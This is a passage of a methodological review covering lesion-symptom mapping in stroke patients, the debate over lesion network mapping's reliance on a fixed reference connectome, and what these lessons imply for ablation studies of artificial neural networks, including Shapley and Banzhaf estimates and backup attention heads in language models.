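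Noise had the opposite effect on the two measures. In one noisy version, patients whose critical area was intact still had a one in ten chance of the deficit. Univariate accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, although 88% of the credit was still misplaced. The rise is partly an artefact, because Zavaglia and colleagues ignored very small contributions only in the noisy simulations. The Shapley method reached 98% accuracy and misplaced 4% of the credit. With two redundant areas, its accuracy stayed at 97% or above, but misplaced credit reached 23% with 10% noise and 53% with 50% noise. In the same two tests, pattern prediction reportedly reached 100% accuracy but misplaced about 95% of the credit, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

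### Where the success came from

The Shapley formula does not explain most of these results, because pattern prediction did about as well without it. In the noise-free simulations, both methods used the same type of regression tree, and pattern prediction misplaced less credit in every row where the two differed. The Shapley method was more accurate for pairs of graded areas, especially under mutual inhibition, where it also detected more of the critical areas (85% compared with 68%). The formula may therefore help when areas interact in complicated ways, but most of the advantage over univariate mapping seems to come from using a predictor that analyzes all the areas together.

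The simulated deficits also suited the predictor unusually well. In the simplest test, a patient had the deficit if damage to one area passed a threshold, and the predictor's inputs recorded whether damage to each area passed that same threshold. One of the 41 input columns was therefore identical to the deficit, so a tree could predict it with a single split. Univariate mapping would also have ranked that area first, but it scored 48% because it reported every area with a significant association. The perfect score does show that a tree ignores collateral damage in the easy case where the critical area fully explains the deficit. Sperber and Umarova similarly object that simulated deficits with one or two sources overstate the performance of any method that favours short lists of regions.

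Graded synergy is harder for a tree because the score is a product of two continuous quantities. The tree has to approximate that product with yes-or-no splits, and splits on irrelevant areas can improve the fit by chance. This probably explains much of the drop to 59%.

The study also favoured the multivariate methods by training each of them in two or three ways and keeping the most accurate result, which is impossible with real patients because nobody knows the true areas. Each critical site was also a whole atlas region, which makes it easier to find, as in the simulations by Sperber and Umarova. The perfect scores strongly suggest that no two areas were damaged in exactly the same patients. The study by Zavaglia and colleagues is therefore good evidence that a joint model can use partial differences between lesions, but it did not test areas that are always damaged together. If A and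 B were such areas, pattern prediction would give both zero, because either can replace the other in the predictor, and the Shapley method would divide the credit according to how the predictor happened to fill in the lesion combinations missing from the data.

### Limb weakness in 272 patients

*Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (Toba, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to movement, whose anatomy is already well known. The researchers tested 272 patients about six months after a stroke and looked for the regions whose damage causes weakness of the left arm or leg. They divided the brain into 150 grey and white matter regions plus one region for the rest of the brain, which makes about $3\times10^{45}$ possible patterns of damage. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the missing scores. The researchers repeatedly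 moved the regions with the smallest contributions into the "rest of the brain" until they had the shortest list of regions for which the rest of the brain made no significant contribution.

Three structures in the right hemisphere remained: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract, and the fibres linking the cortex to the cerebellum through the pons. The corticospinal tract carries movement commands from the cortex to the spinal cord and passes through the internal capsule, so these two results are anatomically convincing. They are also the two structures whose damage was most strongly correlated, and the way the method divided credit between them may reflect the random forest more than the brain. Toba and colleagues regard the cerebellar connection as less certain and accept that collinearity could explain it. They warn that the method "heavily depends on predictors", which correlated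 damage can bias.

The random forest predicted with 95% accuracy whether a patient had left-sided weakness, compared with 80% after shuffling the scores. But only 30 of the 272 patients had it, so predicting that nobody did would have been 89% accurate.

The primary motor cortex did not appear on the list, although it is the best-known source of movement commands. Toba and colleagues suggest that patients with damage there may have recovered by six months, or that the NIHSS misses their remaining loss of dexterity. There may also have been too little data, since only ten patients had damage in or just beneath the motor and premotor cortex.

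## Lesion network mapping and the fixed reference connectome

The methods described so far identify tissue that patients with the same deficit have lost, so they work poorly when those patients have lesions in quite different places. *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization* (Joutsa, Corp and Fox, 2022) reviews a technique for such cases that links symptoms to brain circuits instead of single regions. Two lesions that share no tissue could cause the same symptom if they disturb the same network.

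Aaron Boes and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping in 2015 and applied it to several syndromes, including hallucinations and pain after stroke. Within each syndrome, the lesions hardly overlapped but were connected to the same areas of cortex. More than 200 papers on the method followed. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026) that the method produces much the same network whichever lesions researchers use.

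### How the method builds a map

Lesion network mapping uses a reference connectome, so the patients don't need functional brain scans. The connectome records how strongly activity in each part of the brain correlates with activity in every other part while healthy people rest in a scanner. A commonly used one is based on scans of 1,000 volunteers.

Researchers first place each lesion on a standard brain. For every volunteer, they average the signal across the lesion's voxels and correlate this average with the signal at all other voxels. A t-test across the volunteers then shows where the mean correlation differs from zero, which gives one connectivity map per lesion. Finally, they average the maps or count how many lesions are connected to each voxel. Researchers commonly keep the voxels connected to at least 75% of the lesions.

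The t-test screens out very little. With 1,000 volunteers, an average correlation 0.22 standard deviations from zero passes the usual threshold of t = 7. When van den Heuvel and colleagues ran 50 synthetic lesions through the standard software, 64% of voxels passed on average.

### Every map is a sum of rows

Divide the brain into $R$ regions, and let $C$ be the $R\times R$ matrix of average correlations in the healthy volunteers. Row $i$ of $C$ is the connectivity map of region $i$. Let $M$ be the matrix of lesions, with one row per patient. (This is the matrix called $X$ earlier, except that a lesion covering several regions has its row divided by their number.) Multiplying $M$ by $C$ looks up each patient's connectivity map, and adding up the patients gives the group map:

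$$\mathrm{LNM}=\sum(M\times C)$$

At region $r$ this equals $\sum_s \frac{1}{|m_s|}\sum_{i\in m_s}C_{ir}$, where $m_s$ is the set of regions damaged in patient $s$. The formula uses average correlations in place of the t-test. Van den Heuvel and colleagues compared it with the standard software on 100 real and 100 synthetic lesions, and the maps from the two methods correlated at 0.96 on average.

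Only $M$ comes from the patients. The formula includes no test scores and no data from people without the symptom, so the basic map has the same weakness as a lesion overlay of affected patients alone. The map also depends on $C$, which is the same for every disease.

Suppose the brain has four regions. Region 1 is a hub whose activity correlates at 0.6 with each of the others, while regions 2, 3 and 4 correlate at only 0.1 with one another. Each region correlates perfectly with itself:

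$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0.6&0.6\\0.6&1&0.1&0.1\\0.6&0.1&1&0.1\\0.6&0.1&0.1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Two patients with lesions at regions 2 and 3 share one symptom, and two others with lesions at regions 2 and 4 share a different one.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from lesions at 2 and 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Map from lesions at 2 and 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
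| Row sums of $C$ | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Region 1 scores highest on both maps, even though no patient had damage there. It could be involved in both symptoms, but it would have scored highest anyway because every other region correlates with it.

The two maps differ elsewhere, since region 3 scores high in one and low in the other, but thresholds can erase that difference. If the researchers count only correlations above 0.5 as connections and keep only regions connected to at least 75% of the lesions, region 1 is the only region left in either map, and the two symptoms appear to have the same network.

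If lesions are spread evenly over the whole brain, each row of $C$ enters the sum equally often, and the map becomes the row sums of $C$, which network researchers call the degree of each region. In simulations by van den Heuvel and colleagues, maps from as few as 10 scattered lesions correlated with the row sums at more than 0.44. With 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for these studies, the correlation exceeded 0.62. Adding patients with lesions in new places therefore moves the map closer to the row sums, which are a property of healthy brains.

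### Evidence from published maps

Van den Heuvel told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*) that he first noticed the problem in December 2024, when a network for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression. Some overlap made sense to him, since people with schizophrenia are more likely than average to smoke. But the same network also appeared for migraine, insomnia and vertigo.

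He and his colleagues then collected or reconstructed 102 published maps from 72 studies. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74% of them. Seventy-eight of the 102 maps correlated significantly with the row sums of $C$, in a test that accounted for the similarity of neighbouring tissue. The correlation was 0.97 for a schizophrenia map and 0.70 for a migraine map.

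Researchers rotated the lesions behind a map of disrupted agency (a disturbed sense of controlling one's own actions) to random positions on the cortex 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original, and completely random sites gave 0.84. Rewiring the connectome while preserving each region's number of connections also changed the maps less than one might expect, with correlations from 0.66 for neglect to 0.94 for autism. These results are strong evidence that a basic map can look convincing without containing much information about the disease.

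The evidence that all the maps are alike is weaker. The average absolute correlation between published maps was 0.40, or about 16% shared variance. A typical map correlated at more than 0.6 with about 24 of the others, so a large group of maps are very similar, while many others resemble that group less.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues also tried to predict the maps from nine basic properties of $C$, including its row sums and its division into a few large networks. Where lesion data were available, these properties explained 93% of the variance on average. They conclude that the maps contain no substantive information beyond general features of the connectome. The 93% figure does not establish this, because the weights on the nine properties can differ between maps. For example, the model could fit a map centred on the visual network and one centred on the motor network almost perfectly,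 even though the two maps look very different.

When lesions are clustered, the map can differ from the connectome's row sums. About half the lesions in an amnesia study lay in the thalamus, and its map correlated with the row sums at only 0.12. The map correlated at 0.95 or more with the sum of the rows its lesions had selected, but the formula guarantees a similarly high correlation for any set of lesions. The thalamic rows may well be the right ones for amnesia. The strongest objection therefore applies to maps from widely scattered lesions, where the method seemed most useful.

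### Why symptom scores make a harder case

About 16% of the studies surveyed used a symptom-weighted version. At each voxel, the researchers correlate the patients' connectivity to that voxel with their symptom scores, so people with mild symptoms contribute as well. Apart from a scaling factor at each voxel, the map is

$$\mathrm{sLNM}=\mathbf{sv}\times(M\times C)$$

where $\mathbf{sv}$ holds the standardized scores. These add up to zero, so anything that all the lesion maps have in common cancels out. Suppose three patients have lesions at regions 2, 3 and 4 of the small brain and symptom scores of 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean leaves weights of 1, 0 and −1, and the formula gives 0 at region 1, 0.9 at region 2, 0 at region 3 and −0.9 at region 4. The hub has disappeared, and the argument about row sums no longer works.

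Van den Heuvel and colleagues rely on a different argument. A few broad patterns account for most of the structure in $C$, and any weighted sum of its rows is a mixture of those patterns. If the lesions are scattered and the scores are random, a pattern's expected share of the map's variance grows with the square of its strength in $C$, so a pattern twice as strong as another contributes about four times as much. Unrelated sets of scores often produce maps that follow the strongest pattern, although the sign may be reversed.

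Published symptom-weighted maps fit this account reasonably well. Maps for addiction, for depression in multiple sclerosis, and for anxiety and depression had correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 with the strongest pattern, ignoring sign. The basic properties of $C$ explained 79% of the variance in symptom-weighted maps and 93% in unweighted maps. But the symptom scores determine how the patterns combine and the sign of the result, so a strong resemblance to $C$ does not rule out real information about the symptom. Researchers can test for this information by shuffling the scores among patients and checking whether the real map differs from maps made with the shuffled scores.

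An independent analysis also found that symptom-based maps for unrelated conditions converged, Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the January paper for the journal, posted the analysis as a preprint with her colleagues in March. She thinks the critique is right on this point, but that the shared pattern may be interesting in itself.

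### Comparisons with other patients' lesions

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, reply that they supplement the basic map with a specificity test, which compares the lesions of interest with lesions that cause other symptoms. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026), for example, used 716 control lesions from 22 other syndromes, giving each syndrome equal weight. In the four-region brain, subtracting the second symptom's map from the first leaves 0 at regions 1 and 2, 0.9 at region 3 and −0.9 at region 4. The hub's values cancel because both sets of lesions connect to it equally.

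After the January paper appeared, Siddiqi and Fox re-analysed their data with statisticians to test whether the findings were specific to each condition, as they had believed, or a product of flawed mathematics. They concluded that the findings were specific and that the critics had misunderstood how researchers use the method. They posted the results in February as *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*. Siddiqi told Voyles Askham that he had once shared the critics' doubts but changed his mind after failing to "break" the method with stricter tests.

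Siddiqi also says that van den Heuvel's team did not do specificity testing, but their paper does examine it, mainly through simulation. They argue that a large collection of mixed lesions produces roughly the row sums of $C$, so the specificity test only compares the map with the row sums instead of with zero. That seems more like a reason to use the test, since this comparison is how one would remove the influence of the row sums.

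Their simulations support a better objection, which is that a set of lesions can pass both the basic test and the specificity test because it clusters slightly more than the controls do. The simulations used sets of 50 lesions with no symptom attached and varied how much the lesions overlapped, measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At an average overlap of 0.08, 10% of the sets passed both tests. At 0.16, 64% passed, and above 0.25 almost all did. A symptom could cause that clustering, but so could a difference in which diseases or hospitals the cases came from.

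In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out another limitation of the usual control group. A map that differs from a mixture of 26 unrelated symptoms may not differ from the map of a closely related symptom, so they propose comparing related conditions directly. They did this for anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own deficit, by comparing 95 lesions from people unaware of paralysis with 24 from people unaware of a visual loss. The two groups shared a region in the cingulate cortex, and after they removed the shared pattern, the differences lay mainly in the motor and visual systems. This comparison is fairer, but lesions that cause paralysis or visual loss would probably differ in that way even if awareness played no part.

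### Comparisons with random lesions

A random-lesion null model holds the connectome fixed and asks whether the real lesions produce a higher value at each point than lesions placed at random. In the four-region brain there are six possible pairs of lesion sites:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions at 2 and 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Average of all six pairs | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
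| Difference | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

Region 1 had the highest score, but random lesions would give it an even higher score on average. The damaged sites now stand out instead. Six pairs are far too few for a significance test, but the example shows why hubs should meet a higher standard than other regions.

Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash proposed such null models in a comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, the journal that had published the critique. Cui and colleagues built a similar test by moving each lesion to a random place while preserving its size and shape and the overlap between lesions. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the real map with the results at every voxel.

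| Lesions tested | Number | Where the real map exceeded chance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the visual part of the thalamus |
| Amnesia | 43 | Cingulate cortex and hippocampus |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen |
| Migraine | 11 | Nowhere |
| Mixed conditions | 100 | Nowhere |
| Synthetic lesions | 100 | Nowhere |

This supports a middle position. The migraine map, one of those van den Heuvel and colleagues had singled out, failed the test, as did both sets of control lesions. Results for three conditions passed, and their locations were anatomically plausible. The visual result is the least impressive, because many lesions that cause visual deficits directly damage the visual system, so a conventional lesion analysis would probably find it too. The stuttering result is more interesting but comes from only 20 lesions.

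No one knows the correct network for a set of lesions, so Cui and colleagues also tested the method on locations that became active in functional imaging experiments. Language, movement and social tasks produced the expected networks, which shows that the procedure can recover different networks from the same connectome. However, these locations already lay in the networks the researchers hoped to recover, which may not be true of scattered lesions.

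In their original paper, van den Heuvel and colleagues were doubtful about random-lesion tests. Lesion data were available for 78 of the maps (by coincidence, 78 maps also correlated with the row sums). Of the maps with lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random synthetic lesions, even at a lenient threshold. When they shuffled lesion locations but kept the proportion of lesions in each large network, 71 did not differ significantly. These results are damaging for many published maps, but they do not show that the maps contain no information, because a study of about 20 lesions has little power to detect a modest difference.

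They also object in principle that random lesions always produce similar maps, so the comparison does not cover a meaningful range of alternatives. This objection is less persuasive because the comparison is meant to show what the connectome produces when there is no link to disease. If those maps are all alike, a real difference should be easier to detect.

Other replies appeared within weeks of the critique. Cui and colleagues cite *The diversity of lesion network mapping findings*, by Meng and colleagues, and two more preprints that defend the method's specificity. Petersen and colleagues defend it with permutation tests, and Edelman and colleagues by reducing the number of dimensions in the data. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who does not use the method, told Voyles Askham that the truth lies somewhere between the two sides, because the critique had not shown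 that the maps contain nothing specific to a condition. Van den Heuvel doubted that more testing could overcome a limit inherent in drawing every network from one connectome. In April, Siddiqi and Fox were still waiting for a formal response from his team.

Some later studies have changed their practice. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* (2026) compared 21 lesions that caused somatic symptoms with 97 that did not and, separately, with randomly placed points. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* (2026) explicitly avoids treating a map's overall pattern as evidence of a circuit specific to depression. It tests each patient's sites of tissue loss against an equal number of random sites with the same geometry, using the same connectome for both.

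### What a shared network could mean for treatment

Zalesky and Cash regard the method's tendency to reproduce the large-scale organization of the connectome as biologically meaningful and clinically informative. Highly connected regions may matter in many disorders, and other research supports that idea. But lesion network maps add little evidence for it, because the basic procedure is biased towards those regions whether or not the disease involves them. Van den Heuvel and colleagues show that replacing the connectome with a randomized matrix gives the map the properties of that matrix.

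The question matters in practice because doctors have begun to use the maps to choose where to stimulate the brain. At least seven clinical trials based on the method were under way in early 2026. Luca Cocchi, who co-wrote the critique, told The Transmitter that the method was "probably not salvageable", while Fox replied that the most important test was whether it could help patients. A successful trial would justify using that stimulation site but would not show that the network is specific to the disease, since stimulating a well-connected region might help with several conditions.

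Predicting symptoms in new patients would test the maps more directly. Boes told The Transmitter that his laboratory often predicts symptoms better when it includes the maps, but a 2020 study found that the method could not predict deficits after stroke. Even if a network passed these tests, the mechanism would still be unknown. Tsukazaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, note that correlations cannot show which part of a circuit causes the symptom, or whether doctors should stimulate a target or suppress it. They recommend testing candidate circuits in animals first.

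### A different fault from vascular bias

In a large sample, if a share $p_i$ of the lesions falls on region $i$, the average map at region $r$ approaches

$$\sum_i p_i\,C_{ir}$$

The shares $p_i$ depend on the patients, while $C$ comes from the healthy volunteers. In VLSM, the inferred site shifts because strokes damage some tissue together. In lesion network mapping, the connectome can shift the map towards the same regions even if the lesions show no such pattern. Evenly scattered lesions would remove the vascular error from VLSM, but in the basic network map they make every $p_i$ equal, which reduces the map to the row sums of $C$.

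Both faults can affect the same network map. If most lesions come from strokes, $p_i$ will be high in the tissue that strokes often damage, whatever the symptom. A null model that scatters lesions evenly would correct for the connectome but not for the layout of the arteries, which could then be mistaken for a finding. Stroke patients without the symptom provide a better comparison, because their lesions follow the same arteries and are analyzed with the same connectome.

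## What follows for ablation studies of neural networks

Stroke researchers have to search for informative patients because they cannot choose where a stroke does its damage. In an ablation study of an artificial neural network, researchers choose a component of a trained network to disable, measure what the network can no longer do, restore the component exactly as it was, and move on to another. This follows the same logic as a lesion study, but damage to different parts need not be correlated because researchers can remove each component separately.

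Researchers often reintroduce correlated damage through their choice of what to remove. Some studies remove only whole layers or blocks, so the parts of each are lost together, like tissue supplied by the same artery. Others test only components that are very active or easy to measure, so they provide as little evidence about the rest as stroke studies do about rarely damaged tissue. Removing each component individually avoids both problems but can miss the importance of components that can substitute for each other.

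### Two units and four conditions

Suppose a network performs a task perfectly (a score of 1) when intact, and that only two units, U and V, could matter to it. An experimenter can create four conditions:

| How the task depends on the units | Both intact | U removed | V removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only V matters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The task needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
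| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V disrupts the task unless U suppresses it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter who always removes U and V together sees only the first and last columns of scores. The first four rows then look the same, so the experimenter cannot identify the separate effects of U and V, however many test questions the network answers. Stroke researchers with this problem need patients with damage to only one of the two regions, and such patients may not exist. With a network, the experimenter can separate the effects with two more runs, one removing only U and the other removing only V.

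If either unit is enough for the ability, removing only U or only V has no effect. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that both units are irrelevant, but removing them together abolishes the ability. Joint removals can also mislead. In the last row, removing both units does no harm, although removing U alone severely impairs the ability.

With all four scores, the researcher can calculate the interaction, which is the score with both units intact, minus the two single-removal scores, plus the score with both removed. It is 0 if only one unit matters, −1 if either unit alone is enough, and +1 if the task needs both.

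### Removing components at random

A network with 20 components has about a million combinations of intact and missing components, so researchers usually have to test a sample of them. One way is to toss a fair coin for every component before each run and remove those whose toss comes up heads. For each component, the researcher then subtracts the average performance in runs without it from the average in runs with it.

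VLSM makes the same comparison at each voxel, but collateral damage distorts it. Independent coin tosses remove this error, because every other component is equally likely to be missing in both groups of runs. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ components and $v(S)$ is performance with only the set $S$ intact, the difference is an unbiased estimate of

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

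This is the average effect of component $i$ over every combination of the others, which game theorists call its Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia (2022) used this estimator in *Data Banzhaf* to value training examples, and the same arithmetic applies to a network's components. They also proved that no way of drawing random subsets makes a simple difference of averages equal the Shapley value, which weights subsets according to their size.

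In the table above, U and V each have a Banzhaf value of 1/2 both when the task needs both of them and when either is enough, so the Banzhaf value, like the Shapley value, doesn't distinguish these cases. Estimating the interaction between U and V can distinguish them, and the same runs are enough to do this because about a quarter of them fall into each of the four conditions. In the last row, U has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 and V has a value of −1/2.

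If performance lies between 0 and 1, $m$ runs give every component a standard error of at most about $1/\sqrt m$, so 2,500 runs are enough to bring it down to about 0.02 for all components at once. Drawing random subsets separately for each component and running the network with and without it is also unbiased, but each pair of runs measures only that component's effect. Guaranteeing the same precision for 256 components this way would take 1.28 million runs.

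Choosing which components to ablate by coin toss still takes many runs when effects are small. If a component changes performance by 0.01, it may take 40,000 runs for the standard error to fall to half the size of the effect. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) reports tests in which a newer estimator recovered the most important features more accurately than the coin-toss estimator, especially in larger problems.

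A more serious difficulty is that a network missing half its parts may not work at all. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) studied Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight subnetworks, called "experts", and only two of them process any given piece of text. The study estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders of removal, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic cut accuracy on school maths problems from about 65% to zero.

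Flipping a fair coin for each expert would remove about 128 experts in each run, including about 20 of those 40. The model would probably fail almost every time, so the estimates would all be near zero, making them almost useless even though they are unbiased. Removing experts one at a time in random order avoids this because each run goes from an intact model to an empty one, so some of the comparisons involve models that still work.

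Researchers can instead use a biased coin that removes each component with a smaller probability $p$. The tosses are still independent, so they prevent correlated damage, but the result is now an average over mostly intact networks. The standard error follows the earlier formula for a voxel damaged in a share $p$ of patients, so with $p=0.05$ and the same spread of scores, matching the precision of a fair coin takes about five times as many runs. Any two given components are both removed in only one run in 400, so few runs show what happens when a component and its backup are both gone.

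### Removing a group can hide its parts

In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped particular games from starting, but they called it "grossly misleading" to read this as a map of how the chip works.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and each connection separately and tested each removal in 512 trials of 16 games. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal, which produced about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

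Removing neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, hardly changed the score. Cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other single removal. Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". An input from another neuron increased neuron 0's activity, and the loop suppressed that activity. Without the loop, the network produced "no action" far too often. Cutting the input as well restored the network's performance.

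This is the last row of the table, with the loop as U and the input as V. As in that row, the loop had a positive Shapley value and the input a negative one. Neuron 0 also ranked as the most important by Shapley value, although removing it alone had seemed harmless.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing one element at a time gives biased results. Their data also support a narrower conclusion, because removing single connections instead of whole neurons did reveal the loop's importance. Removing neuron 0 hid it because that always removed the input too. But single cuts could not explain why the loop mattered, since cutting the input alone had almost no effect. The study covers one very small network, so it shows that such cancellation can happen but not how common it is.

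The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) guards against this kind of cancellation. Under its definition, components are unimportant only if the output stays the same whichever subset of them is removed. If the test only removed them all at once, two components that cancel each other out could pass. Testing every subset is impractical, so the method samples random combinations, some of which weaken a component instead of removing it.

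Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer usually contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and a feed-forward network, which processes the information at each position separately. Removing a whole layer therefore removes many parts with different jobs. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examined models with fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. In one model, the removal skipped an entire layer, but in another it disabled one of two parallel paths and left the rest of the layer working. The study therefore compares the size of the loss only within each model, using matched random removals as controls. Such controls can show that a layer matters more than a random one, but not which of its parts is responsible.

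Removing a single component can also cause collateral damage. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes networks that label each item in a sequence and rescale their internal signals using statistics pooled along it. This pooling can create a path that carries information between positions. Removing a component can also remove this path, and the component's measured effect then includes the effect of losing the path. In networks with such a path, the loss after removal differed roughly tenfold from the loss after retraining without the component. Choosing components at random would not correct this error, because the path disappears whenever the component does.

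### Choosing candidates by convenience

Large models have too many components to test them all, so researchers often start with the most active ones. But in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) found that activity can be a poor guide to what a unit contributes, because a unit's effect also depends on how later parts of the network transform its signal. Selecting units by activity can therefore include irrelevant ones and miss important ones.

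The size of a unit's weights (the strengths of its connections) is also an unreliable guide to its importance. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In networks of up to about 50 neurons trained without a penalty on large weights, average weight size was almost unrelated to the neurons' Shapley values. The relationship was much stronger in larger networks and in those trained with a penalty, so weight size may be a usable shortcut in one network but not in another.

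Gradients give a quick ranking of a network's components, because they measure how much a small change in each component's weights would affect the network's error. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared this ranking with the accuracy a small transformer lost without each of its 20 components. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 in networks that reversed lists of numbers, but 0.27 in ten networks that sorted lists, and in one of those ten it was −0.18. The gradient ranking tended to place attention heads in early layers too high and those in the last layer too low. A researcher who tested only the components with the largest gradients would have missed some of the most important ones.

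A measurement method can limit the search in the same way. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, earlier studies of how networks compensate for damage measured each component's direct effect on the output, which is a less reliable measure further from the end of the network. They argue that this is why all the compensating components found so far have been in late layers.

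Random controls can show whether the selected components matter more than others. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a general model and a medical one by removing the five highest-ranked components and ten random components from outside the top 20, one at a time. One attention head stood out for understanding jargon. Removing it lowered accuracy by 6.49% in the general model and 7.29% in the medical one. No component stood out for identifying jargon, and in the medical model the most harmful random removal lowered accuracy by 1.10%, more than removing any of the top five did. Because components were only removed one at a time, the tests could have missed those whose role other components can take over.

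### Components that back each other up

The best-studied example of backup comes from GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work identified three attention heads that write the correct name to the output and eight that act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin by which the model preferred the correct name.

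Removing the three main heads reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups' output at its original level, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups were compensating.

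They also proved that, in the intact network, a completely dormant backup can have the same activity and gradient as an irrelevant component, and the same lack of effect when removed alone, so no score based only on those measurements can separate the two. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of removing each candidate with the main heads present and again without them, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows.

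This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The improvement depended on removing the right heads first, because when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three that caused similar disruption, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. A researcher therefore needs to know the main components first, and an incomplete list could leave some backups hidden.

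The evidence is weaker outside this example. Gong and colleagues tested the method on eight other models, using induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. The heads they selected accounted for more of the behaviour than random heads did in all eight models, but for more than the next most likely induction heads in only five. In other tests on GPT-2 small, the ranking correlated only weakly with how much each head compensated for the damage (0.12 on average).

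Ye found a similar pattern in the sorting networks among components whose importance gradients had overestimated. Removing one lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares it with the average loss per component, and the sum of the individual losses would be a fairer comparison. Ye's counts suggest three or four such components per network, which would give a sum of about 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that, which is still strong evidence for backup, but the 14-fold figure exaggerates it.

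Another approach starts with a disrupted network and restores components one at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call two components an AND gate if the function needs both and an OR gate if either is enough. Removing one part of an AND gate stops the function, but restoring one part to a disrupted network does not bring it back. With an OR gate, the function survives the removal of one part, and restoring one part is enough to bring it back. Most methods rely on removal, so they tend to find only part of each OR gate, or none of it. Chen and colleagues combine removal and restoration. For two units, this fills in all four columns of the table. They found that OR gates typically connect alternative paths for the same function.

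Compensation can occur without a backup that switches on after damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some components constantly oppose others, and that removing one side ends this opposition. Suppose one component adds 10 points to the correct answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 3. Removing the first also removes the 3-point penalty, so the score falls by only 7 and the experiment underestimates the first component's effect.

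Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers varied the strength of those neurons' signal and measured the response of 81 later units. The response changed roughly linearly in 68 of them, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. This supports constant opposition over sudden activation in these models, but only for one task. The researchers also chose units linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of opposing to reinforcing units may differ elsewhere in the networks.

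### Stroke maps as a standard for language models

A damaged language model makes errors, but no independent record shows which human ability, if any, each of its components corresponds to. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) proposes using stroke patients as an outside standard. Two of its authors own stakes in companies with patents on the method.

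They analyzed patients with lasting aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke, 214 of whom had taken a picture-naming test and 184 a sentence-completion test. They sorted the errors into types, such as words with a related meaning ("goat" for "sheep") and words with similar sounds ("sheeb"). For each of 24 left-hemisphere regions, they then fitted a linear regression that used a patient's mix of errors to predict how much of the region the stroke had destroyed. The best regression for naming explained 26% of the variation in damage, and the best for sentence completion explained 21%.

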